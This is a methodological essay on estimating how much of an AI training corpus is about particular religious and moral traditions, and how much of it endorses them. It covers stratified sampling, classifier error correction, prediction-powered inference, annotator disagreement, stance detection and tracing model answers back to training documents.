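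| Attitude expressed | How does the page treat each tradition it discusses? | Endorses, rejects, mixed, only reports, unclear |
| Genre | What kind of text is it? | Scripture, sermon, legal ruling, news, encyclopedia, blog, advertisement, other |

A Christian tract against Buddhism would get "Buddhism", "Christian", "rejects" and "other". An encyclopedia article on Buddhist history would get "Buddhism", "not stated", "only reports" and "encyclopedia". The auditor can use the same set of readings to calculate the share of text about a tradition, the share that endorses it, and a minimum for the share written by its adherents. The last is a minimum because adherents also write texts that don't mention their tradition, such as a pump manual by a Buddhist engineer, which would get "not stated".

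*Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) gives some evidence on how well people can fill in the genre and topic fields. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues hired 12 annotators to label 9,100 English sentences by genre, from a list of 11, and by topic, from Dewey's library classes. Three annotators labelled each sentence. The annotators then labelled blocks of five sentences in the same way.

| Task | Agreement (κ), one sentence | Agreement (κ), five sentences |
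|---|---|---|
| Genre, 11 options | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Topic, 10 options | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Topic, 100 options | 0.42 | 0.38 |

More context helped annotators label genre, so readers in the Sikhism audit should see the whole page if possible. Agreement on topic was lower with the longer list, which suggests that the list of traditions should start short and include finer divisions, such as Sunni and Shia, only where the auditor needs them. The annotators could also tick a box when they were unsure. This box is easy to add, and the genre labels they marked this way were wrong more often than the rest.

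### How rarity increases the reading

Let *p* be the true share and *r* the margin of error the auditor will accept, as a fraction of that share. For a 95% interval, a simple random sample needs

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *r*²) documents.

If Sikhism is the subject of 0.05% of C4's documents and the auditor wants a margin of plus or minus 20% of the estimate, the sample must contain about 192,000 documents (*n* = 3.84 × 0.9995 ÷ (0.0005 × 0.04)).

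| True share | Documents to read for ±20% | Expected number that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 91 |
| 0.5% | 19,100 | 96 |
| 0.05% | 192,000 | 96 |
| 0.005% | 1,920,000 | 96 |

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many documents qualify, which here is about 90. The rest are read only to find those. Reading 192,000 documents at one a minute would take 3,200 hours. At the €34.21 an hour that Barrett and colleagues paid, reading each document once would cost about €109,000, and halving the margin of error would quadruple that.

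### Using a classifier to choose what people read

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of documents people must read. The auditor divides the corpus into groups (strata) and samples each one separately. Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues used it in *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* to estimate how many of the 45,820 entries in an electronic archive of US government notices were real documents rather than title pages, indexes or blanks. One of them judged 200 random entries, which gave an interval more than 3,100 documents wide. They then wrote a short program to split the archive into likely real documents and likely junk, and sampled 200 entries across the two strata. The interval shrank to under 1,000 documents because each stratum was nearly all of one kind.

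For a rare category, dividing the texts into strata by a classifier's scores can reduce the number of labels needed. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested this for harmful social media posts in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. If 4.1% of posts are harmful, a simple random sample needs 2,247 labels to estimate that share within 20%. In their simulations, a stratified sample needed only a few hundred.

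Suppose the classifier in the Sikhism audit accepts 529,000 documents, which the auditor puts in one stratum. A second stratum holds 3.6 million rejected documents that either scored fairly high or contain a word such as "gurdwara" (a Sikh place of worship). The remaining documents go in a third.

| Stratum | Documents in C4 | Documents read | Found to be about Sikhism | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
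| Accepted | 529,000 | 3,000 | 930 | 164,000 |
| Near misses | 3.6 million | 3,000 | 14 | 16,800 |
| Everything else | 360.9 million | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor estimates each stratum's total by multiplying its size by the fraction of its sample that qualified. The three totals add up to 180,800 documents, or 0.050% of C4. The 95% interval for the first two strata combined is about 168,000 to 193,000 documents.

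The last stratum may hold qualifying documents even though the readers found none in their sample. When none of *n* random documents qualifies, the true share could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.01% of the stratum's 360.9 million documents, or 36,000 qualifying documents. Adding these to the top of the interval gives a cautious range of 168,000 to 229,000, and the auditor would publish a share of 0.050% with a range of 0.046% to 0.063%. The readers have read 36,000 documents, less than a fifth of the number a simple random sample would need.

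Most of that reading went into the stratum where they found nothing, so an auditor might want to skip it. But without it, nobody would know how much text the classifier misses. *Sensitivity*, which is another name for recall, depends on the rejected documents as well:

sensitivity = true cases accepted ÷ (true cases accepted + true cases rejected).

Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients with a positive test get a full examination. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes a standard correction, which scales up the checked cases from both the positive and the negative group. It can't work if nobody checked the negative group. In the Sikhism audit, the correction gives a sensitivity of 164,000 ÷ 180,800, or 91%, but if the last stratum held 36,000 missed documents, sensitivity would be 76%.

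Neyman allocation, the usual rule for dividing the reading between strata, makes each sample proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no label, the standard deviation is the square root of *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share within that stratum. By this rule, the accepted documents and the near misses each need about 3,000 readings. But the auditor has to estimate the standard deviations first, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out, and this works badly for very rare categories. A pilot sample from the last stratum would almost certainly contain no Sikh documents. The stratum's estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign it no reading, even though it is the largest stratum.

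Hochberg and colleagues avoided this by combining their pilot sample with a reader's prior guess about each stratum. Even with common categories, the rule is sometimes less accurate than sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, as *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found in experiments on evaluating models.

### A count of something just as rare

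Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, did a similar audit of 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports. They wanted to count the reports that mention a pregnant person involved in the crash, about 0.1% of the total. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports. A language model that returns probabilities instead of text then checked them all and confirmed 5,333.

To estimate how many reports the keywords had missed, the researchers ran the same model on 499,306 random unflagged reports, and it picked out 45. People read 42 of them and confirmed 14, which implies about 148 missed reports in the whole collection. The final estimate was 5,467 reports, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

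This method needs far less human reading than the last stratum of the Sikhism audit because a model screens the text first. But it assumes that the model flags nearly every relevant report the keywords missed. Rafe and Das tested this assumption by having people read 1,446 of the unflagged reports, including all those the model came closest to flagging, and found no further pregnancies.

They also had an unusually good keyword, the letters "pregnan", which appear in 5,318 of the reports and so in almost every true case. "Sikh" might work nearly as well for Sikhism. No word appears in nearly all utilitarian reasoning or Confucian family advice, and a model trained to recognise these mainly from textbook examples could miss the same pages that keywords miss.

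### Correcting the classifier's own count

Suppose the auditor reads nothing and simply runs a classifier whose developer has published its error rates. The raw count will be wrong, but there is a formula for correcting it, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let π be the true share, Se the sensitivity, and Sp the *specificity*, the fraction of other documents that the classifier correctly rejects. The classifier accepts a fraction Se of the true cases and a fraction 1 − Sp of everything else, so the share it reports is

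*q* = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (*q* + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

If the true share is 0.05%, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% correctly flags 0.045% of the text and wrongly flags about 0.1%. The total, 0.145%, is almost three times the true share, and more than two-thirds of it is false alarms. The formula corrects 0.145% back to 0.05%.

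This works only if the auditor knows the specificity almost exactly.

| Specificity the auditor assumes | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.106% |
| 99.9% (correct) | 0.05% |
| 99.85% | below zero |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. To know the specificity well enough for a margin of 20%, the auditor would need about 474,000 documents that people had confirmed were not about Sikhism. That is more than twice as many documents as people would have to read for a simple random sample.

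*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 3.2%, and the correction sets any reported share below that to zero. The correction also assumes that error rates are the same for all pairs. An audit of traditions making the same assumption would need to check whether its classifier is as accurate on sermons as on encyclopedia articles.

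Rafe and Das used the formula only on the reports their keywords had flagged. About 78% of these were true cases, so a small error in specificity hardly mattered. They say applying it to the full collection would have been invalid. An auditor whose readers have sampled every stratum doesn't need the formula, because the readings directly estimate the true share in each stratum.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

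*Prediction-powered inference* also uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a classifier, but it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average machine label over a very large set and subtract the classifier's average error, measured on documents that people have also labelled:

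estimate = average machine label − average of (machine label − human label).

In the Sikhism example, the classifier reports 0.145%. If it overstates the share by 0.095 points on the human-labelled sample, the estimate is 0.05%. The idea is close to an old method in survey sampling, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²ₑ ÷ *n* + σ²ₘ ÷ *N*),

where σ²ₑ is the variance of the classifier's errors, σ²ₘ is the variance of its labels, *n* is the number of human labels and *N* the number of machine labels. With hundreds of millions of machine labels, the second term almost vanishes. The width then depends on whether the classifier's errors vary less than the human labels themselves.

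For a common category, adding a classifier's labels usually reduces the number of human labels needed. Suppose 5% of documents are about religion and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. A margin of plus or minus 10% of the estimate would require about 7,300 human labels on their own, but about 2,200 if they were combined with the classifier's labels.

For Sikhism, the method would raise the number of human labels needed for a 20% margin from 192,000 to about 403,000. The classifier is wrong on about 0.105% of documents, while only 0.05% are about Sikhism, so its errors vary more than the human labels do. *PPI++* (2023) deals with such cases by giving the machine labels a weight between zero and one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, for any fixed weight, the estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is biased. With the best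 weight here, about 0.31, the auditor would need 138,000 human labels, a saving of 28%, which is much less than stratified sampling gives. Auditors can also combine the two methods, and *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found that dividing the data into strata narrowed the intervals further.

The method assumes nothing about how the classifier works, but it makes assumptions about the data. In its basic form, the human-labelled documents must come from the same distribution as the rest, so an auditor can't use a convenient set of well-known Sikh websites as the labelled sample. The classifier must also not be trained on the documents used to measure its errors, or it will look more accurate than it is. If human labels are scarce, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a version that uses the same labels for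 training and correction.

The formula also assumes the human label is correct. That assumption is close enough to true for a question such as whether a page is about Sikhism, but it is much less safe for the attitude field.

### The Moralization Corpus

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, tested how consistently people can tell moral argument from a mention of a moral subject. They define a moralization as a passage that uses a moral value to support a demand. A passage demanding that politicians answer for neglecting child poverty qualifies, but a description of a study of child poverty doesn't. In each moralization, annotators marked the moral value, the demand, and the people or groups involved, such as those making the demand and those who would benefit. If the demand was only implied, they wrote it out as a sentence.

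The researchers searched German texts for about 3,000 words that can signal morality and labelled 11,503 short passages. They come from seven genres: letters to the editor, interviews, parliamentary debates, opinion columns, court reports, Wikipedia discussions and non-fiction books. Two annotators first decided independently whether each passage was a moralization, and their agreement was κ = 0.71.

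Neutral mentions of values outnumbered moralizations in every genre. The kind of moralization also varied by genre. Speakers in parliament stated 66% of their demands openly, compared with 53% across all genres. Fairness was especially common in Wikipedia discussions, where editors argue about rules. An auditor who compared two traditions without recording genre could therefore mistake a difference between debates and books for a difference in moral outlook.

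The share of moralizations depended heavily on who labelled the passages and how thoroughly. It was 18% in most of the corpus and 45% in the test portion. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to an extra round of expert review in the test portion. They also gave 150 of the test passages to new groups to label, all with the same instructions.

| Who labelled the 150 passages | Share labelled as moralizations |
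|---|---|
| Students with a few months' experience | 23–24% |
| Experts, on average | 38% |
| Language models | 59% |
| The corpus's own final labels | 49% |

For a sample of 150, the usual 95% margin is about eight percentage points, but the students' and experts' estimates differ by 14 points. A larger sample would narrow the margin without bringing the two groups closer. An auditor who published only the sampling margin would therefore understate how uncertain the share is.

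### Measuring disagreement

An auditor can learn very little about a rare category from the simplest measure, the percentage of documents on which two readers agree. Suppose two readers each mark ten pages out of 10,000 as Sikh, and five of those pages are the same. They agree on 99.9% of pages, yet each marked only half of the pages the other did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.50. When the set of readers varies from page to page, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 and 1 have the same meanings.

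Agreement also depends on the question. Two of Rafe and Das's readers reached a κ of 0.944 on whether a report mentions a pregnancy, not counting reports that either had marked as uncertain. Readers disagree more often about what a page's author thinks of a religion, so the auditor should report agreement separately for each field.

Leaving out uncertain cases can make a model look more accurate than it is. Rafe and Das set aside 15 such reports, then checked how the result would change if their model had been wrong on all of them. Specificity would have fallen from 100% to 97%. That drop makes little difference among their flagged reports, but it would ruin a correction applied to a whole corpus.

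### When disagreement is an error

Some disagreement is carelessness, and auditors can look for it. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tried two measures on three datasets that researchers use to train moral-foundations classifiers. The first, *entropy*, measures how widely the labels for one text are spread:

entropy = −(sum over labels of *P* × log *P*),

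where *P* is the fraction of the text's labels that are of that kind. It is zero if everyone chose the same label and highest if everyone chose a different one. The second, the *silhouette coefficient*, rates a single annotator's label. A program calculates how similar in meaning the text is to others with that label and to those with the next closest label. If a text labelled "care" looks much more like the texts labelled "authority", the label gets a low score.

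Removing the labels with the lowest silhouette scores improved classifiers on all three datasets. Removing the texts with the highest entropy clearly helped only on the tweets. In the news dataset, each annotator looked for just one foundation per article, so many sentences had a single label and therefore zero entropy, even if that label was wrong.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The researchers removed the noisy labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test sets also lost their hardest cases. They also warn that filtering could remove labels from particular groups, and suggest giving priority to labels from minorities. If four readers label a page that mocks turbans, and only the one Sikh among them calls it hostile, either measure might mark that label for removal.

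### When disagreement is a different reading

An alternative is to model each annotator separately. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) did this in *Learning Moral Diversity* for 35,108 tweets, each labelled for moral foundations by three to eight of 23 annotators. A standard classifier predicts the same label for a tweet whoever reads it. Ren and colleagues added a layer that adjusts the prediction for each annotator. The simple version of this layer uses three numbers per annotator, and a larger version uses many more.

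| Foundation | Standard classifier (F1, %) | Gain with simple version | Gain with larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |

The F1 scores measure how well each model predicts what a particular annotator chose, and the gains are in percentage points. Knowing who the annotator was would not help if the disagreement were random. It helped most with purity and authority, two of the foundations the annotators agreed on least.

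Annotators can differ in predictable ways for reasons other than their moral views. Ren and colleagues found that the simple version did about as well when they replaced its learned numbers with how often each person used each label, so part of what it captures may be that some people apply labels more freely than others. The larger version did much worse at predicting the group's combined label, so it can't simply replace an ordinary classifier.

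Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or backgrounds, so their results can't show whether a person's tradition affects how they read. An audit of traditions could test this by giving the same pages to several readers from a tradition and several from outside it, and asking them to state their standpoint if they are willing. It would need more than one reader from the tradition because, with only one Sikh reader, the auditor couldn't tell whether a reading reflected the tradition or that person's habits.

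The readers would then discuss the pages they labeled differently, and the auditor would keep their original labels. If a reader changes a label because they had overlooked a paragraph, the disagreement was an error. If the codebook doesn't cover the case, the auditor can add a rule and have both groups label similar pages again. If the readers understand the page and the rule but still disagree, with Sikhs mostly on one side, the auditor should treat the disagreement as a real difference in interpretation.

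A majority vote would hide that difference, and its result would depend on how many readers of each kind the auditor had hired. If the Sikh readers judge 140 of the 930 pages about Sikhism hostile and the other readers judge 90 hostile, the auditor should publish both figures, 15% and 10%, each with its own interval.

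## Why a tradition's share does not show what the text endorses

Sikh and non-Sikh readers may disagree about whether a page is hostile to Sikhism, but they would all agree that it is about Sikhism. To find out which moral views a corpus promotes, an auditor needs to know not only each text's subject but also its stance, meaning what it endorses, rejects or merely reports.

### How subject and stance come apart

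Much of the text about a religion only reports what its followers believe or do. A local newspaper article about a Saturday street closure near a synagogue might explain that observant Jews don't drive on the Sabbath. The article states the rule but doesn't recommend it. A topic classifier could still give the article the same label as a rabbi's essay on why Jews should keep the Sabbath.

Hostile text can look even more religious than friendly text. A pamphlet that quotes 20 verses of the Bhagavad Gita to ridicule them may contain more Hindu scripture than a temple's website. Counting positive and negative words doesn't reliably identify hostile text, for the same reason it failed to measure attitudes to Jews and Arabs in C4.

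Followers of a tradition also disagree with each other. If one Anglican bishop writes a page in favour of blessing same-sex couples and another writes a page against it, both pages endorse Anglican Christianity. An auditor would count two Anglican pages, although the bishops give opposite answers to a moral question.

The share can be too low as well as too high. A personal-finance column might advise readers to give away a tenth of their income, much like the biblical tithe, without mentioning religion. A topic classifier would probably label it as finance. It's unclear whether the auditor should count it as religious, because the columnist may have taken the idea from a secular charity.

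The number of pages can be a poor guide to the number of people who hold a view. If 300 newspapers print the same agency report about a new pope, the corpus may contain 300 pages about Catholicism by one journalist, unless deduplication removes the copies. Someone could also use a language model to generate 5,000 pages of Bible verses for new parents, just to sell advertising. Those pages would appear to endorse Christianity even if no believer had written or read them.

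### A thousand pages about one religion

Suppose a topic classifier labels 1,000 pages of a corpus "Islam", and readers sort those pages by genre and attitude. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Genre | Pages | Endorses | Rejects | Only reports | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 340 | 5 | 25 | 290 | 20 |
| Blogs and forums | 190 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Encyclopedias and teaching material | 180 | 5 | 5 | 165 | 5 |
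| Advertisements and listings | 150 | 10 | 0 | 130 | 10 |
| Sermons and devotional writing | 70 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Scripture and commentary | 40 | 35 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Religious rulings | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 80 | 630 | 80 |

Only 21% of the pages about Islam endorse it. If those pages make up 0.5% of the corpus, pages that endorse Islam make up about 0.1%.

Counting only pages that endorse a religion could reverse a comparison between Islam and Buddhism. If newspapers write less about Buddhism, a larger share of the pages about it may endorse it. For example, if the corpus also has 500 pages about Buddhism and 300 of them endorse it, there are twice as many pages about Islam but fewer that endorse it.

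The result also depends on whether we count pages or tokens. If the 40 pages of scripture and commentary average 10,000 tokens and the other pages average 800, the pages that endorse Islam hold 42% of the tokens, twice their share of pages. A quality filter that scores encyclopedia articles above sermons would lower the figure, perhaps without changing the total amount of text about Islam.

Even among the 210 pages, only some support any given teaching. Perhaps 20 of them discuss whether a Muslim may take out an ordinary mortgage with interest, and in 14 the answer is no. An auditor measuring how much of the corpus teaches against such mortgages would have found 14 pages out of 1,000.

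### Religious language in climate texts

The amount of religious text also depends on whether descriptive mentions of religion count. *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on about 886,000 sentences from the websites of four secular environmental organisations, including Greenpeace, and five religious ones.

The first method labeled a sentence religious if it contained any term from a list of religious terms, grouped by tradition. The researchers compiled the list mainly from two handbooks on religion and ecology. For the other two methods, they asked GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B whether each sentence contained religious language.

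| Sentences from | Word list | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular organisations | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Religious organisations | 11.9% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| All nine | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The word list found twice as much religious language as GPT-4o mini did, partly because the researchers had told GPT-4o mini to exclude descriptive references, which a word list can't do. They rewrote the prompt this way after early tests in which GPT-4o mini often labelled plain descriptions as religious, such as a sentence about the apostles' time in prison.

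The word list also flagged ordinary uses of words with a religious history, such as a Greenpeace sentence about farmland "devoted" to raising animals. It missed a line from Psalm 121 that both models recognised, because the line contains none of the listed terms.

GPT-4o mini and the word list gave the same label to 98% of sentences, but mostly because so few sentences are religious. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o mini agreed with the word list on only about a third of the sentences the list flagged. Beijen and colleagues read many of the disputed sentences closely, but they had no human-labelled answer key, so their figures show how far the methods differ but not which is most accurate.

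The models seem to detect some kinds of religion better than others. The researchers regard "Mother Earth", which appears in 1,229 sentences, as religious because of its place in Indigenous and nature-based spirituality, although scholars dispute its origins. GPT-4o mini labelled 34% of these sentences religious, and Llama 37%. Beijen and colleagues suggest the models may associate religion mainly with the large organised faiths. If so, an audit that used these models would undercount Indigenous traditions more than Christianity.

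Each model also labelled copies of the same sentence inconsistently. One sentence about the heartbeat of Mother Earth occurs 12 times in the data. GPT-4o mini labelled two of the copies religious, and Llama labelled seven religious. An auditor should therefore remove copies before labelling, or at least give every copy the same label.

### Disagreement within a tradition

Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *FaithfulBench* that followers of a tradition agree about some things, so knowing that a page is Protestant may tell an auditor something about its moral advice. They were building a test of whether chatbots give advice that fits the user's religion, and they needed to know if one set of correct answers would work for all Protestants.

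Researchers wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions. A language model answered each question once for each of seven traditions (Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal and Anabaptist), using only the texts that tradition considers authoritative. Two models then compared the answers blind, and a third settled their disagreements.

The concrete advice from all seven traditions was the same on 78% of the questions, differed only in emphasis on another 6%, and differed in substance on 16%. The differences in substance were mainly about the use of force, oaths, rules for the body and the calendar, money, and household matters.

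The label "Protestant" therefore seems to carry some information about a page's advice, but the 78% may be too high for web text. One family of models wrote and compared all the answers, and it may have understated differences that a Baptist or Methodist theologian would notice. Kadous and colleagues noted splits within each tradition, such as those between Lutheran churches, but didn't resolve them. People also tend to argue online about what they disagree on, so the disputed questions may make up more than 16% of web text.

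An earlier version of the test showed that the differences can matter. It used one guide for six families of Protestant denominations. On a scale from −1 to +1, models given the guide averaged +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios and +0.32 on Methodist ones. The researchers dropped that version because the scores depended on which denomination the guide resembled.

Even when a tradition's members agree, its label helps predict a page's moral advice only if other traditions would advise something different. Seven Protestant traditions might all tell a man to visit his sick father, but a Catholic, a Confucian and a secular counsellor probably would too. The comparison of Protestant answers didn't test how many of the shared answers were distinctively Protestant.

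### Tracing moral answers to training documents

Some researchers have worked in the opposite direction, starting from a model's moral answers and looking for related text in its training data. They use OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches for word-for-word matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

1. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur in the training data. A passage can't continue past the end of a sentence.
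2. It estimates how rare each passage is by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens. It then keeps the rarest passages, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match those of the question and answer.

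The search takes a few seconds, even with trillions of tokens, because the developers have sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it. Finding a passage is then like looking up a word in a dictionary.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this method to study OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the same institute. They traced 26,382 English answers to moral questions and a smaller number in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For the English answers, 96.4% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining.

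This is weak evidence that the model gets its morals from pretraining, because nearly all of the training data is pretraining data. The table compares the retrieved documents with the sizes Liu and colleagues report for the three training stages. Mid-training is a short stage between the other two and uses a much smaller set of documents.

| Training stage | Retrieved documents | All training documents | All training tokens |
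|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 96.4% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Mid-training | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Post-training | 2.8% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

Pretraining's share was slightly lower than it would have been if documents had been picked at random, while post-training documents turned up about 50 times as often as their number would predict. Farid and colleagues suggest that text from the later stages may match because it contains step-by-step explanations similar to the model's answers, which wouldn't make it the source of the moral views.

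The researchers also classified the language and cultural origin of the retrieved documents that had a web address. About 97% of the documents for English answers were in English, and 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. The documents for English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers came mostly from the matching cultural region. The origin of many documents for Arabic and Spanish answers was unclear. Answers in languages other than English, especially Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, also matched some documents from the English-speaking West.

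The most frequent matches for English answers included a textbook chapter on ethics in management, a debate page about utilitarianism and its rivals, and a Christian pastor's blog. A match with one of these sources does not show what stance the answer took. For example, a phrase such as "the greatest good for the greatest number" could match the debate page whether the model was defending utilitarianism or attacking it.

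Copies affect these counts too. An article on the sociology of morality appears to be at two web addresses, each with exactly 7,280 matches. A monthly archive of the pastor's blog and a post from that month also have the same total, probably because the archive reprints the post.

Both groups of researchers warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused an answer. The model might have learned a common phrase from thousands of other pages. It might also have learned a moral rule from many sermons and restated it in new words, which would leave no match. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the documents and see if its answers changed. Mathematical methods can estimate the result without retraining, but Liu and colleagues say these methods need too much computing power for trillions of tokens.

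Farid and colleagues found that only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers overlapped with the retrieved passages. Nearly all the overlap was in the model's reasoning and explanations, with about 1% in its final decisions. They conclude that the model generalises from its training text instead of copying moral judgements. That conclusion is plausible, but the overlap is low partly because the tool keeps only the rarest passages.

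They also argue that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different local sources, because the sources varied by language but the reasoning was mostly similar. However, their main analysis of moral reasoning used a different model, Qwen-3.5-27B, from their analysis of sources. To support this conclusion properly, they would need to study both in the same model.

### Why models' silence about religion is not a measure of the corpus

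Comparing a corpus with how often models bring up religion may also mislead an auditor. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. On average, religion came up in only 8.4% of the models' answers, even counting passing references to prayer or a priest.

This rate can't be compared with the 4.8% of tokens that WebOrganizer labelled Religion, because it counts answers with any mention of religion rather than text on pages mainly about it. Wingate and colleagues also chose the 150 questions from a pool of 343 because they had the largest mismatch between the models' answers and what people in a survey expected, so the rate for everyday questions in general could be quite different.

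Post-training also affects which topics appear in a model's answers, so the answers may leave out a religion that the model has learned a good deal about. When Kadous and colleagues added one line telling the models that the user was a practising Muslim, the average score for Sunni Islam rose by about half a point on their scale from −1 to +1. The training data hadn't changed, so a lack of text about Islam can't alone explain the low score without that line.

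### What a count can still tell an auditor

A tradition's share does limit how much text about that tradition a model could have been trained on. If 0.01% of a corpus of ten trillion tokens is about Jainism, the corpus contains at most a billion different tokens that argue for Jainism by name. This limit holds whatever stance the pages take, but it doesn't cover a vegetarian blog that teaches non-violence towards animals without mentioning Jainism.

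Counts are also useful for comparing corpora, even if each count is wrong. An auditor who runs the same classifier on two corpora, with the same error rates on both, will find that many of the false alarms cancel out:

measured change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and a tradition's true share rises from 1% to 2%. The measured share rises from 2.78% to 3.56%. Both levels are far too high, but the measured change of 0.78 percentage points is fairly close to the true change of one point. The ratio would mislead an auditor, however, because the true share doubled and the measured share rose by only 28%.

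The comparison fails if the error rates change. For example, if the second corpus contained more news and specificity fell to 97%, the measured share would rise by about one point even if the true share stayed at 1%.

The climate study shows that such comparisons can be useful but can fail where religious language is rare. All three methods ranked the five religious organisations in the same order, though the levels differed. Among the secular organisations, which used little religious language, the World Wildlife Fund came first by the word list but third by both models.

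Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, made a similar comparison for politics. They used the same pair of language models to label random documents from several corpora as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by 1.77 to 1 in Dolma 3 (the corpus for Olmo 3) and by 2.55 to 1 in The Pile.

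The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, especially among news articles. If we ignore false alarms, a different mix of news and other web pages could explain at most about a 16% difference between the two ratios. The actual difference is 44%, so The Pile probably leans further left.

Comparing two traditions within one corpus is riskier, because the classifier's error rates can differ between them.

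### Detecting stance automatically

An auditor could try to measure endorsement directly with stance detection, in which a model classifies a text as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a target. *SICI* (2026), which studies when language models fail at this task, lists several standard benchmarks, including SemEval-2016 Task 6, VAST and P-Stance. The SemEval benchmark includes atheism as a target, but all its texts are tweets.

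Ceron and colleagues tested stance detection on documents from a pretraining corpus. For each of eight broad policies, they used GPT-5.4 mini to classify whether a document discussed the policy, whether it took a position, and which side it took. To check the results, two people labelled 200 documents from the Dolma corpus. The table gives the agreement between the two people and the model's accuracy for five of the policies.

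| Policy | Human agreement (κ) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.89 | 79% | 85% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 0.80 | 86% | 99% |
| Law and order | 0.66 | 69% | 79% |
| Liberal society | 0.55 | 83% | 74% |
| Restrictive financial policy | 0.48 | 72% | 81% |
| Average of all eight | 0.66 | 78% | 84% |

The model's overall F1 score was 0.81, which is good for such a difficult task. But its recall was lowest on "liberal society", which covers civil rights, gender equality and the rights of minorities, and the two people also agreed less than average on it. Of the eight categories, this is probably the closest to disputes between moral traditions.

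The researchers also chose test documents close in meaning to statements about the policies, so precision would probably be lower on a random sample. An auditor of religious text could reduce this problem by first selecting pages with a topic classifier.

Even then, errors would distort the balance between support and opposition. Suppose a stance classifier finds 85% of the pages with each attitude in the table about Islam, and wrongly assigns that attitude to 5% of the rest. It would report 218 pages that endorse Islam, close to the true 210, but 114 that reject it instead of 80. Ceron and colleagues summarise stance with the formula

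net stance = (support − oppose) ÷ (support + oppose),

which runs from −1 to +1. The true net stance in the table is 0.45, and the classifier would report 0.31. The formula also leaves out neutral pages, so the 630 pages that only report on Islam would have no effect on it.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the net stance of each training dataset with the answers of the model trained on it. Across the eight policies, the correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is better evidence of a link between training text and model behaviour than a topic count could be, because it compares the positions in the text with the positions in the model's answers.

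A correlation between a model's answers and its training text still doesn't show that the text caused the answers, as the researchers acknowledge. The four pretraining corpora were so similar in stance (average correlation 0.96) that a model's answers might match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Each correlation between a corpus and its model's answers also rests on only eight policies, and the one for The Pile was not statistically significant.

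Endorsement is harder to measure for religions than for policies because each religion contains many teachings. A page might endorse fasting during Ramadan but reject a ban on music. The auditor would therefore need to ask about one teaching at a time and test the classifier on a set of human-labelled pages for each teaching.

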